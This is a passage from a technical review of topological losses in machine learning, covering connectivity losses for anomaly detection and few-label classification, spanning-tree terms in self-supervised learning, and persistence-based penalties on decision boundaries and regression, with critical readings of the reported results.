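Branching also raised the AUC on CIFAR-10, from 0.70 with no branches to 0.75 with 32 and 0.78 with 16. (Hofer and colleagues do not give the number of stored images for these figures, so they need not conflict with the 0.76 in the table.) The total number of dimensions was 160 in every case, and the reconstruction errors were almost equal. All these networks used the connectivity loss, so the 8-point difference between 16 branches and none comes from the branching or from how it interacts with the loss. Branching may help by making the loss effective, as Hofer and colleagues argue. It also changes the score from a single count to a sum of 16 separate counts, which could help even without the loss. Testing a branched network trained without the connectivity loss would separate these explanations,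 but Hofer and colleagues report no such test.

The closest thing to one is their comparison of different values of λ with 16 branches. For λ of 10 or more, the connectivity loss fell in almost the same way during training. With λ = 1, the reconstruction loss dominated, the codes were less evenly spaced, and the AUC was lower. The architecture, data and scoring rule stayed the same, so this is the best evidence that the connectivity loss itself helps. But the scoring radius also stayed at 2. If a weak connectivity loss spaces the codes differently, a radius of 2 no longer suits them, and a better radius might recover some of the lost AUC.

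The loss makes one radius usable across data sets. An encoder trained on CIFAR-100 produced death times close to 2 on unseen CIFAR-100 images, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet. This is valuable in one-class learning, where the user has no examples from outside the class with which to tune a radius. It is unknown how much the loss contributes to the 7-point lead over ADT beyond this convenience.

Later work on anomaly detection gives a reason to doubt that even spacing is best for this task. In *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues (2025) argue that distance-based detectors need normal examples in a compact cluster, well away from anomalies. They criticise training methods that push normal examples apart, because this spreads out the class the detector is meant to recognise. The connectivity loss also pushes apart any two codes joined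 by a tree edge shorter than η, and it shortens gaps between groups when those gaps exceed η. Lunardi and colleagues instead pull all normal examples together and push them away from artificial outliers, such as rotated images.

### Lengthening the tree instead of fixing its edges

A fixed η also has to suit the dimension and the batch size. Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues (2025), in *T-REGS*, avoid choosing one by making the minimum spanning tree as long as possible while keeping the codes near a sphere of radius 1. For n codes, their added loss is

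L = −(γ/n) · (length of the tree) + (λ/n) · Σ (‖zᵢ‖ − 1)²

Without the second term, the codes would move apart forever. Mordacq and colleagues compute the tree with the software that Hofer and colleagues wrote for the connectivity loss, but they apply it to self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images by giving two altered versions of the same image similar codes. The network can do this trivially by giving every image the same code, or less obviously by using only a few of the available dimensions. A long spanning tree rules out the first and discourages the second.

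They prove that for up to d + 1 points in a d-dimensional ball, the tree is longest when the points lie on the surface and are all equally far apart. For three points in a disc of radius 1, this is an equilateral triangle with sides of √3 and a tree of length 2√3 ≈ 3.46. The proof uses the fact that the tree on n points is never longer than 2/n times the sum of all pairwise distances. The equidistant arrangement has the largest sum, and its tree length equals this bound. More than d + 1 points cannot all be equidistant, but for very large random samples the tree is longest when the points are uniformly distributed.

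This study compares existing methods with and without the added term, unlike the one-class experiments. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's features for two standard self-supervised methods.

| Data set | BYOL | BYOL with tree term | Barlow Twins | Barlow Twins with tree term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 65.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
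| ImageNet-100 | 80.3% | 80.8% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% | 67.2% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

Accuracy rises in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 2 points. Most of the baseline figures come from earlier papers, so the smallest gains could reflect differences between training runs. The weights need careful tuning when the tree term is the only protection against collapse. In 50-epoch trials on ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 25.7% to 66.1% depending on the weights, and with some settings the codes collapsed completely.

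## Compact classes in a classifier's last hidden layer

The connectivity loss ignores class labels, so it can pull data from different classes together. In *Topologically Densified Distributions* (2020), Hofer and colleagues apply the same loss to one class at a time. They compute it on the outputs of a classifier's last hidden layer, which feed a linear output layer, and aim to improve accuracy when training on only a few hundred labelled images.

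### From unseen images to connected samples

The classifier can be written as γ∘φ, where φ maps an image to its representation and γ is the linear output layer. γ divides the representation space into decision regions, where D_k is the region for class k. The representations of random class-k images follow a probability distribution Q_k, called the push-forward distribution of that class. Q_k(D_k) is the share of all class-k images, seen or unseen during training, that the network classifies correctly.

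Hofer and colleagues prove that if this share, Q_k(D_k), is above 1 − ε for each of K classes, the error rate is at most Kε. The factor K covers the case in which images of different classes have the same representation. Without such overlaps, the error rate is a weighted average of the class error rates, so it is at most ε.

The next premise is that the network fits every training image with some margin, so that a small ball around each training representation lies inside the correct region. Any unseen image of the class whose representation falls in such a ball gets the right label, so it helps if more of Q_k lies near the training representations.

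Hofer and colleagues use connectivity for the remaining step, which is to concentrate the probability there. They call a set of points β-connected if every edge of its minimum spanning tree is shorter than β. The distribution Q_k is (b, c_β)-connected if b random members of the class form a β-connected set with probability at least c_β.

### The concentration theorem

Take any region M of the representation space, such as the union of the balls around the training points. Let p be the share of the class inside M, and let q be the share that lies in M or within lβ of it, for a whole number l. If Q_k is (b, c_β)-connected, then

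1 − c_β ≥ Ψ(p, q; b, l)

Ψ is the probability that, out of b random members, at least one lies in M, at least one lies more than lβ away from M, and at most l − 1 lie in between. Such a sample cannot be β-connected. A chain from M to the distant point would have to cover at least lβ in steps shorter than β, and would need at least l points in between. For l = 1 the formula is

Ψ = (1 − q + p)^b − p^b − (1 − q)^b

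Ψ falls as q rises, so the inequality sets a minimum for q. The table gives the smallest share of the class that can lie in or near M when M contains 10% of the class and b = 8.

| Probability that 8 members are β-connected | Within β of M | Within 2β of M |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 90% | 31% | 47% |
| 99% | 52% | 68% |

The theorem guarantees extra probability around M only if M is large enough. With b = 8 and c_β = 90%, M must contain more than 1.3% of the class.

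Hofer and colleagues state two further conditions for better accuracy. The enlarged region must still lie inside D_k, so the training points must be more than lβ from the decision boundary. The training images must also be representative enough for p to be reasonably large. Nobody knows p in practice, so the theorem gives no error rate for an actual network.

The theorem also holds for every region M, including one on the wrong side of the boundary. If 10% of a class lies in a misclassified region, the same 31% must lie in or within β of that region. Connectivity rules out wide gaps within a class but does not keep the class small. Sixteen points in a row, each just under β from the next, are β-connected and span almost 15β. The theorem therefore implies better accuracy only if something else, such as a classification loss that favours large margins, keeps the whole class away from the boundary.

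### Batches drawn from one class

In training, Hofer and colleagues build each mini-batch from n = 8 sub-batches, each with b = 16 images of a single class. They add the connectivity loss with β as the target distance, summing |d − β| over the 15 death times d of each sub-batch and then over the sub-batches.

The theorem requires only that death times be below β, but the loss also penalises death times that are too short. Hofer and colleagues tried penalising only the long ones and found this less effective. They cannot explain why, but suggest that keeping the points apart preserves useful variation in the gradients.

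The theorem concerns random members of the class, but the loss acts on training images, so connectivity has to carry over to unseen images. Hofer and colleagues checked this on 500 random sub-batches each from the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Death times rose with β on both training and test images, but were slightly longer and more variable on test images.

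### Results with 250 to 1,000 labels

The experiments used 250 labelled images from MNIST, 250 from SVHN, and 500 or 1,000 from CIFAR-10. Each data set has ten classes. The network for SVHN and CIFAR-10 had nine convolutional layers with dropout, and the one for MNIST had four such layers. Both used batch normalisation and ended in a 128-dimensional representation.

The competing methods also add a penalty to the ordinary classification loss. The Jacobian penalty limits how much small changes in the input affect the output. DeCov reduces the covariance between units of the last hidden layer, and VR reduces the variance of each unit. The class-wise versions, cw-CR and cw-VR, compute the covariance and the variance, respectively, separately for each class. The table gives test error in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

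| Method | MNIST, 250 | SVHN, 250 | CIFAR-10, 500 | CIFAR-10, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 7.1 ± 1.0 | 30.1 ± 2.9 | 39.4 ± 1.5 | 29.5 ± 0.8 |
| Jacobian penalty | 6.2 ± 0.8 | 33.1 ± 2.8 | 39.7 ± 2.0 | 29.8 ± 1.2 |
| DeCov | 6.5 ± 1.1 | 28.9 ± 2.2 | 38.2 ± 1.5 | 29.0 ± 0.6 |
| VR | 6.1 ± 0.5 | 28.2 ± 2.4 | 38.6 ± 1.4 | 29.3 ± 0.7 |
| cw-CR | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 39.0 ± 1.9 | 29.1 ± 0.7 |
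| cw-VR | 6.2 ± 0.8 | 28.4 ± 2.5 | 38.5 ± 1.6 | 29.0 ± 0.7 |
| Class sub-batches only | 7.1 ± 0.5 | 27.5 ± 2.6 | 38.3 ± 3.0 | 28.9 ± 0.4 |
| Sub-batches and topological loss, best β | 5.6 ± 0.7 | 22.5 ± 2.0 | 36.5 ± 1.2 | 28.5 ± 0.6 |
| Sub-batches and topological loss, β from validation | 5.9 ± 0.3 | 23.3 ± 1.1 | 36.8 ± 0.3 | 28.8 ± 0.3 |

All rows except the last show the lowest test error over a range of settings, which favours the competing methods. But choosing β by validation required a second labelled set as large as the training set, so the 250-label results used 500 labels in total.

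The fairest comparison is with class sub-batches alone, because drawing batches by class already lowers the error on three of the four tasks. The topological loss with a validated β improves on that baseline by 4.2 points on SVHN and 1.2 on MNIST, both large relative to the uncertainty in a ten-run average. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 1.5 points with 500 images, half the standard deviation of the sub-batch runs, and only 0.1 points with 1,000 images.

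Weak baselines are a common problem in this field. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (*Image Classification with Small Datasets*, 2022) compared ten specialised methods with an ordinary classifier on five data sets, mostly with 50 training images per class. Careful tuning raised the ordinary classifier's average accuracy from 57.7% to 70.2%, and only one specialised method clearly beat it. They did not test the topological loss, but Hofer and colleagues' plain network reached 60.6% accuracy with 500 CIFAR-10 images, while Brigato and colleagues' tuned classifier reached 55.2% on a slightly harder version of the test set. The networks differ, but the gains from the topological loss are unlikely to come from an unusually weak baseline.

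### Whether concentration explains the gain

Hofer and colleagues tried to observe the concentration directly in two CIFAR-10 networks, trained with the topological loss on 500 and 1,000 images. They drew balls around training representations and counted how many test images fell inside, then how many more did when they enlarged each ball by 1.4. They used 1.4 rather than the training value of β = 0.8 because death times are longer on test images. The enlargement captured more extra test images in the network trained on 1,000 images, especially when the balls were small.

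They take this as strong evidence that concentration occurs on real data, but it does not show that concentration lowers the error. Both networks used the topological loss, so there is no comparison with a network trained without it. Concentration was also stronger with 1,000 training images than with 500, even though the loss barely helped with 1,000. More training data would probably make the test representations more concentrated even without the loss.

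Other methods of tightening classes did worse in the table. cw-VR, which directly reduces the variance within each class, had an error of 28.4% on SVHN, against 23.3% for the topological loss. But Hofer and colleagues ran the competing methods with ordinary batches of 32, which contain about three images per class, too few to estimate the variance reliably. They do not report running cw-VR on their class sub-batches, which would show whether the spanning tree matters or whether any method of tightening classes would work as well.

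Brigato and colleagues tested OLÉ, a class-tightening loss that compresses each class into a low-dimensional subspace and makes the subspaces of different classes as perpendicular as possible. Its accuracy matched the tuned classifier's on their version of CIFAR-10 (55.19% against 55.18%), but was 4 points higher on medieval handwriting and 4 points lower on bird species, so tighter classes do not reliably improve accuracy.

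### Compactness relative to the gap between classes

A competing theory takes the distance between classes into account. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, prove that for a fixed encoder and m training images, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ R_γ + average over classes of (Lip_c / γ) · Var_c + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

An image's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score, and R_γ is the share of training images with a margin of at most γ. Lip_c measures how fast the margin can change as the representation of an image in class c moves. Var_c is the expected distance between two random sets of points sampled from the class, where distance is how far the points in one set must move on average to form the other. Classes should therefore be compact relative to the margin that separates them.

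This difference matters because β is an absolute length. If we halve all representations and double the weights of the output layer, the network makes the same predictions. The bound also stays the same, because Var_c halves while Lip_c doubles, but every death time halves. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that the right β depends on the scale of the output layer, which weight decay influences.

Chuang and colleagues also tested how well such measures predict the generalisation gap across many trained networks. On one set of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the margin alone scored 0.4, and dividing it by their measure of spread raised the score to 40.9. Dividing by total feature variance instead gave 38.2, so much of the improvement may come from correcting for scale rather than from measuring compactness within classes.

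*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends this bound to graph neural networks, which repeatedly average each node's features with those of its neighbours. More layers make each class more compact but also bring the classes closer together, so depth can help or harm. A training penalty based on the bound tightens classes without using persistent homology. It improved accuracy, most of all on graphs whose neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes.

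Compact training classes can also be misleading. Long training shrinks the last-layer representations of each class almost to a point, a phenomenon called neural collapse. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes a bound according to which collapse on the training data favours generalisation. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the representations of test images did not collapse in any of their settings. As they raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, test classes became tighter while training classes became looser.

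Hui and colleagues also trained networks to separate animals from objects and then retrained them to distinguish eight individual classes. Networks that had collapsed more before retraining did worse afterwards. The penalty on short edges works against this kind of collapse, which may be why Hofer and colleagues found it useful, but they did not test this explanation.

### Later evidence from text and from class boundaries

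García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, used the same loss on the language model RoBERTa, which they trained on 1% of a set of Amazon reviews to predict star ratings. They wanted to combine an encoder trained in one language with an output layer trained in another. To make the two compatible, they described each text by its similarity to 768 reference texts.

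Applying the loss only before or only after this conversion made the results worse. Applying it in both places, with weights from an extensive search, raised accuracy from 49.9% to 50.5% for a French encoder with an English output layer. The standard deviation over five runs was at least 1 point in both cases, so the gain could be due to chance. The average error in predicted stars rose slightly. This study is too different from the image experiments to count as a replication, and it provides little evidence that the large gain on SVHN carries over to language models.

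Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examine the first premise more directly in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*. They fit a linear classifier to a frozen network's representations and count how many held-out examples lie in a thin band around the classifier's boundary. In one test, doubling the representations along the direction perpendicular to the boundary reduced the number of labelled images needed per class from 3.62 to 2.08, while doubling them along a direction parallel to the boundary changed it by only 0.02.

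Neither change shortens any distance, so no class becomes more compact as measured by H0 death times. Fewer labels sufficed because the examples lay farther from the boundary. This supports the premise that unseen examples should lie well inside their decision region, but it is evidence against absolute compactness as the cause. The test is somewhat circular, because Zhang and colleagues used all the labels to find the perpendicular direction, and stretching along it makes the answer easier to find.

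Lowering the count near the boundary does not always improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the output layer to lower it, their measure fell by 16 to 36%, but accuracy also fell by up to 0.17 points. When they trained a whole network on CIFAR-100 with a related penalty, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1%, compared with 54.6% for either weight decay or a margin penalty. They did not compare against a topological loss or measure how closely test images gather around training images.

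## Penalising complicated decision boundaries

*A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2019) penalises the shape of a classifier's decision boundary, in particular the small islands around stray training points. The losses described so far act on the positions of codes instead.

### The robustness of a boundary component

With two classes, the classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. For inputs in the plane, each region of one class surrounded by the other adds a separate closed curve to the boundary.

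Chen and colleagues define the robustness of a component c of the boundary as the smallest change in f that removes it:

ρ(c) = min over g of max over x of |f(x) − g(x)|

where g ranges over the functions whose boundary no longer has c as a component. (Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns changes to the input.)

In Chen and colleagues' main example, the boundary consists of a U-shaped curve and two closed loops of similar size. Inside the left loop is a basin whose lowest point has a score of −0.55. The lowest pass out of the basin is a saddle at +0.21. Raising the basin's floor by 0.55 would remove the loop. Lowering the saddle by 0.21 would also remove it, by joining the basin to the negative region beyond. The loop's robustness is the smaller of these two changes, 0.21. The right loop has a robustness of 0.83. Only four training points cause the left loop, two inside it and two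 between it and the U-shaped curve, but a penalty on length or curvature would penalise both loops similarly.

### Finding the components with a merge tree

To find all such basins and saddles, the program evaluates f at the vertices of a graph that covers the input space. It then runs a version of H0 persistence in which points enter in order of score:

1. Add the vertices from the lowest score to the highest, each with its edges to vertices already present.
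2. Label each connected group by its lowest vertex.
3. When a new vertex q joins two groups, end the group whose lowest vertex p has the higher score, and record the pair (p, q).
4. Keep only the pairs with f(p) < 0 < f(q), which are basins that lie below sea level and join another group above it.
5. Repeat with −f to find peaks, and add one last pair made up of the lowest and highest vertices of all.

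The merge tree records which groups join and when. Chen and colleagues prove that for a smooth f on a box-shaped domain, the pairs correspond one to one to the components of the boundary, and that ρ(c) is the smaller of |f(p)| and |f(q)|. Sorting the vertices takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the graph.

If four points in a row have scores −0.9, 0.21, −0.55 and 0.8, the boundary crosses the row three times. In the upward sweep, the second point joins the first and third, which gives the pair (−0.55, 0.21). The sweep of −f pairs the same two points, and the last pair is (−0.9, 0.8). The three crossings therefore have robustness 0.21, 0.21 and 0.8. Lowering the second point's score by slightly more than 0.21 removes two crossings at once.

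### The penalty and its gradient

The penalty is the sum of squared robustness over all components except the strongest, since a classifier needs some boundary:

L_topo = Σ ρ(c)²

For the four points it is 2 · 0.21² ≈ 0.09. Let p\* be whichever vertex of a pair has the score closer to zero. The gradient with respect to the weights w is

∇L_topo = Σ 2 f(p\*) · ∂f(p\*)/∂w

If p\* is a local minimum where f is negative, gradient descent raises f(p\*), which removes the negative region around it. If p\* is a saddle where f is positive, gradient descent lowers f(p\*), which connects the negative regions on either side. Like the distance-based losses, the penalty is differentiable almost everywhere.

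Because the robustness is squared, the penalty pushes hardest on the most robust components it does not exempt. In the example, the push on the critical score is 2 · 0.21 = 0.42 for the left loop and 2 · 0.83 = 1.66 for the right one. The penalty alone therefore cannot single out the spurious loop, and preserving the genuine one depends on the classification loss. The push also weakens as a component nears removal. Carrière and colleagues give a version that sums the robustness without squaring it, so the push stays constant until the component is removed.

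Chen and colleagues test the penalty on kernel logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers. Its score is

f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ))) − ½

where k(x, xᵢ) is a Gaussian similarity between x and the training point xᵢ. Changing the score at one critical point also changes it nearby, over a distance set by the width of the Gaussian, so the sparse gradient does less harm here than it does in a point cloud. With more than two classes, the program computes the penalty for each class against the rest and adds the results.

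### What the neighbour graph misses

Chen and colleagues rescale two-dimensional inputs to a unit square and use a grid of 300 × 300 vertices. Grids are infeasible in high dimensions, so for all other data they use the training points as vertices and join each one to its three nearest neighbours.

This graph contains no information about f between training points, so it misses any island without a training point. If f rises above zero and falls again between two neighbouring points with negative scores, the graph still joins them, so two regions are counted as one. A region whose parts connect only through space without training points looks like several islands. The graph may also have separate pieces, and groups in different pieces never merge, so the algorithm records no pair for them.

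*Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which labelled samples reveal a boundary's topology. If the true boundary is a circle of radius 1 and the classes don't overlap, the theorem requires samples of both classes within about 0.086 of every point on the circle, which takes at least 37 samples per class near the boundary. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, concern a different complex, and cover loops as well as components, so counting components alone may take fewer samples. Still, the number needed rises steeply with dimension, and several of Chen and colleagues' data sets have only a few hundred examples.

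Chen and colleagues justify the graph by its success in clustering. But clustering depends on where the data are dense, whereas a good decision boundary often runs through regions with few data.

### Results for kernel logistic regression

The baseline is the same classifier with an L1 or L2 penalty on its weights instead of the topological one. Chen and colleagues divide each data set into six folds, test on each fold in turn, and choose λ and the kernel width by cross-validation on the other five.

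The label-noise test uses 1,000 points from two interlocking half-moons, with a share of the training labels corrupted. The comparison includes ordinary logistic regression and two methods that penalise the boundary's geometry, Euler's elastica and differential geometric regularisation. The table gives test error in per cent.

| Corrupted labels | Logistic regression | Euler's elastica | Differential geometric | Kernel, norm penalty | Kernel, topological penalty |
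|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.6 | 17.9 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| 5% | 19.3 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 10% | 19.2 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| 20% | 19.8 | 30.6 | 30.2 | 19.5 | 19.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method has a bigger advantage on noisy data. This is true relative to the two geometric methods, whose errors rise to about 30%. But its advantage over the same classifier without the topological penalty never exceeds 0.3 percentage points and does not grow with the noise. Kernel logistic regression is almost as robust to the corrupted labels without the penalty, and so is ordinary logistic regression, which has the lowest error of the five at 10%.

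The next table gives the errors on real data. The first six sets come from the UCI repository, a public collection of small data sets, and the last two are biomedical.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Norm penalty | Topological penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECT | 267 | 22 | 18.31 | 17.54 |
| Congress | 435 | 16 | 4.12 | 4.58 |
| Molec. | 106 | 57 | 19.10 | 12.62 |
| Cancer | 286 | 9 | 29.00 | 28.31 |
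| Vertebral | 310 | 6 | 12.56 | 12.24 |
| Energy | 768 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Kidney cancer proteins | 243 | 166 | 31.38 | 26.81 |
| Brain activity (fMRI) | 1,092 | 19 | 34.07 | 33.24 |

Two averages in the 2018 preprint do not match the rows they summarise, and both mistakes favour the topological penalty. On the six synthetic data sets, the norm-penalised classifier's average error is printed as 21.63%, but the six rows average 17.16%. The topological penalty averages 16.92%, so its gain over the norm penalty is 0.2 points instead of 4.7. On the six UCI data sets, the topological penalty's average is printed as 11.80%, but the six rows average 12.64%. The norm penalty averages 13.94%, so the gain is 1.3 points instead of 2.1. The proceedings version repeats both mistakes. With the corrected averages, the topological penalty still has the lowest average error of all the methods in both groups.

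Most of the UCI gain comes from the Molec. data, where the gain of 6.5 points is about seven of the 106 examples. The average gain on the other five sets is under 0.3 points. Across all 14 data sets, synthetic and real, the penalty lowers the error on 11, leaves it unchanged on two and raises it on one. Neither version of the paper reports standard deviations, so it is hard to tell how many of the small gains are real.

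The Molec. result is also weak evidence about boundary topology. Its graph has about 88 training points in 57 dimensions, far too few to trace the boundary. On such a graph, the penalty mostly weakens the scores of training points that disagree with their three nearest neighbours. This may well reduce overfitting, but it would do so regardless of the true boundary's shape.

### A simple boundary can still overfit

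The topological penalty can be zero even when a classifier has fitted pure noise. If any number of points on a circle are given random labels, the points of one class are the corners of a convex polygon that contains none of the others. A score that is negative on the polygon and positive at the remaining points classifies every point correctly. Its boundary is a single closed curve, so the penalty is zero.

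Hacquard, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Topologically penalized regression on manifolds*, use this arrangement to prove that bounding a model's total persistence, the sum of the lifetimes of all features, does not in general bound its capacity to overfit. On an interval, functions with total persistence at most V can fit only a limited number of arbitrary labels with a given margin, but in two or more dimensions there is no limit if V is at least twice the margin. Something else, such as the kernel width, therefore has to limit the capacity to overfit.

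The same weakness affects the penalty's repairs. In Chen and colleagues' example, opening a channel removes the left loop with less change to the classifier than filling the basin. With a channel, the training points inside the loop stay on the same side of the boundary, so if their labels are wrong, the classifier still fits them. Only filling the basin would change the predictions for those points. This may be one reason the penalty barely helps with corrupted labels.

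### Deep networks

The penalty depends only on the output function f. In a deep network, its gradient reaches the hidden layers through ∂f(p\*)/∂w, but the penalty does not favour any particular arrangement of the hidden representations and can fall without changing them. For example, halving all the output layer's weights and biases halves f everywhere, which leaves every prediction the same and reduces the penalty to a quarter of its value.

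Nigmetov, Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Regularization via Persistence-Sensitive Optimization*, observed a similar failure. They trained a five-layer network and applied the gentler loss from the first section, which penalises only features with a lifetime below a threshold ε. The loss pushed the whole function towards a constant. Its gradient acts only at critical points, and nothing constrains the rest of the function. Adding a term that rewarded the large features either had no effect or made the values explode.

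Their alternative first constructs a simplified target function g. It uses the merge tree to find basins and peaks with a lifetime below ε, then levels each one to the value at which it joins a larger branch. The resulting g is within ε of f and has only the large features. Training then takes five to ten steps to reduce ‖f − g‖². Every point on a small peak receives a gradient, and any change to a large peak raises the loss. The procedure runs only when the validation loss goes up, and it uses a separate optimiser to avoid disturbing the momentum of ordinary training.

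For classifiers, Nigmetov and colleagues simplify the confidence, which is the highest output minus the second highest. They build a graph by joining neighbouring training points, add randomly shifted copies of the points to fill it in, and cut every edge whose endpoints the classifier assigns to different classes. A mislabelled point then appears as a small peak of confidence.

In a label-noise demonstration, they shuffled 20% of the labels of 3,000 points from three Gaussian clusters and trained a network with five hidden layers until it overfitted. From epoch 450, they simplified the confidence after every epoch, keeping only the three highest peaks. The validation loss fell by more than 20%. The effect was larger than Chen and colleagues found, but the experimenters knew the right number of clusters. The network had also already overfitted when simplification began, so the demonstration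 does not show that simplification works better than stopping the training earlier.

The broader tests covered six regression and seven classification data sets from UCI, again with five hidden layers. The method reduced the regression error by 6.9% on average compared with no regularisation, and by about 4% compared with L2 regularisation. On five of the six regression sets, the reduction relative to L2 was one unit in the last printed digit. The table gives the classification accuracy.

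| Data set | No regularisation | L2 | Topological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin cancer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wine | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Semeion | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Vertebral | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wireless | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SPECT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Letter recognition | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The topological method beats L2 by an average of 0.9 points, but by only 0.2 when the Wine data set is excluded. Nigmetov and colleagues report the best setting for each method. L2 has one hyperparameter to tune, while the ranges they list for the topological method allow 240 combinations on Wine, so part of the gain may come from the wider search. However, the method scales much better than its predecessor and can handle data sets with more than 40,000 data points.

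### Islands and loops in image classifiers

Small tabular datasets and wide layers allow many islands, but large image classifiers may have few. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that if no hidden layer is wider than the input, each class generally occupies one connected region. For networks with several hidden layers, the proof requires activation functions that take every real value, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. In a two-class problem where both regions are connected, the boundary has only one component, so the exact penalty is zero. A neighbour graph could still show several islands by mistake, and the penalty would then act on those errors.

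Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, proposed a direct test of whether a class's decision region is connected. Their program draws a straight line between two images of the same predicted class. If the line leaves the region, the program moves the midpoint back into it and repeats this on each half. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) report in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* that this line of work often found nearly straight paths between such images.

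A connected region can still contain a hole that a loop winds around. Chen and colleagues say their penalty extends to such loops, but their experiments cover only connected components, as do those of Nigmetov and colleagues. The big-step method described earlier (*Topological Optimization with Big Steps*, Nigmetov and Morozov, 2022) can also change loops. It needed about a tenth as many steps in their experiments, but each step is slow.

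Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether image classifiers have loops that a penalty could remove. They joined four images of one predicted class into a loop and tried to span it with a surface that stays inside the class. Their program divides the surface into patches, checks the predictions at sampled points on each, and splits any patch that fails. It moves any new interior corner with the wrong class back into the right one. The surface passes if every patch has the right class at all sampled points, or has the right class at its corners and is smaller than half a grey level per pixel.

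They tried 1,000 loops in each of six standard ImageNet classifiers, and the program filled all 6,000. As a control, they ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less. The ImageNet classifiers' regions could therefore have very small holes, or larger ones that none of the tested loops surrounded.

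Ordinary training seems to make the regions simpler by itself. On CIFAR-100, all 2,000 loops in trained networks passed, but only 877 of 1,520 did in randomly initialised ones. The random networks put almost every image in one class until Swaminathan and Akgün adjusted the networks' scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. For the ImageNet classifiers, though, a penalty on loops within a class would have had nothing to remove in any tested case.

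### Regression

Regression has no decision boundary, so Hacquard and colleagues penalise the fitted function at every height. They write it as f = Σ θᵢΦᵢ, where the Φᵢ are waves of increasing frequency on a graph of neighbouring data points, and add one of two penalties:

Ω₁ = Σ |θᵢ| χ(Φᵢ)

Ω₂ = χ(Σ θᵢΦᵢ)

Here χ is the total persistence, which can include loops as well as components. Loops matter because a peak produces one. As the level rises, the region where the function lies below that level first surrounds the peak, forming a loop, and then closes over it. Ω₁ penalises the total persistence of each wave separately and removes waves that explain too little of the data. Ω₂ penalises the total persistence of the finished function. Using Ω₁ to select waves and Ω₂ to fit them worked best overall.

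Total variation, a standard penalty that adds up the steepness of a function, is less sensitive to fine noise than total persistence. For example, 100 pyramids of width and height 0.1 cover a unit square, and their total persistence is 100 · 0.1 = 10. Covering it with pyramids of width and height 0.01 takes 10,000, and the total persistence rises to 100. The total variation is 2 in both cases, because the slopes are equally steep.

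Hacquard and colleagues prove that if the true function is a combination of the first p waves, the Ω₂ estimate approaches it as the number of data points n grows, and that the excess persistence shrinks in proportion to p/√n. The theorem applies to the best possible solution, which gradient descent may not find because Ω₂ is not convex.

The table compares the two-step method with the lasso, which penalises Σ|θᵢ| without topology, and with kernel ridge regression, a standard smoother. It gives the root mean squared error over 100 runs. The Swiss roll is a rolled-up sheet, and the last two tasks use photographs of a toy cat at different angles.

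| Task | Lasso | Topological | Kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, 1,000 points, noise 0.5 | 0.174 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| Torus, 1,000 points, noise 1 | 0.290 | 0.209 | 0.222 |
| Swiss roll, 500 points, noise 0.2 | 0.422 | 0.398 | 0.186 |
| Swiss roll, 500 points, noise 0.7 | 0.549 | 0.489 | 0.526 |
| Cat, one angle, 60 training images, no noise | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Cat, two angles, 800 training images, noise 1 | 0.351 | 0.273 | 0.290 |

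The topological method beats the lasso in every row. Kernel ridge regression does far better than the topological method on the Swiss roll when there is little noise, but falls behind as the noise grows. On the cat with two angles, each does better on two of the four data splits. The topological method's gains under noise are clearer than those of the boundary penalty, but they come from models with a fixed set of waves and no hidden layers.

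## Imposing a chosen shape on a representation

A designer who knows that cells pass through a cycle, or that a social network has two factions, can use a loss that favours that shape instead of computing the shape from the data. *Topologically Regularized Data Embeddings* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives losses for clusters, circles and branching shapes, and adds them to standard embedding methods such as PCA and UMAP. An extended version with the same title (Heiter, Vandaele and colleagues, 2023) corrects a flaw in the optimisation and overturns several earlier findings, including one on how easily the method produces a shape that the data do not have.

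### Writing a shape as a list of bars

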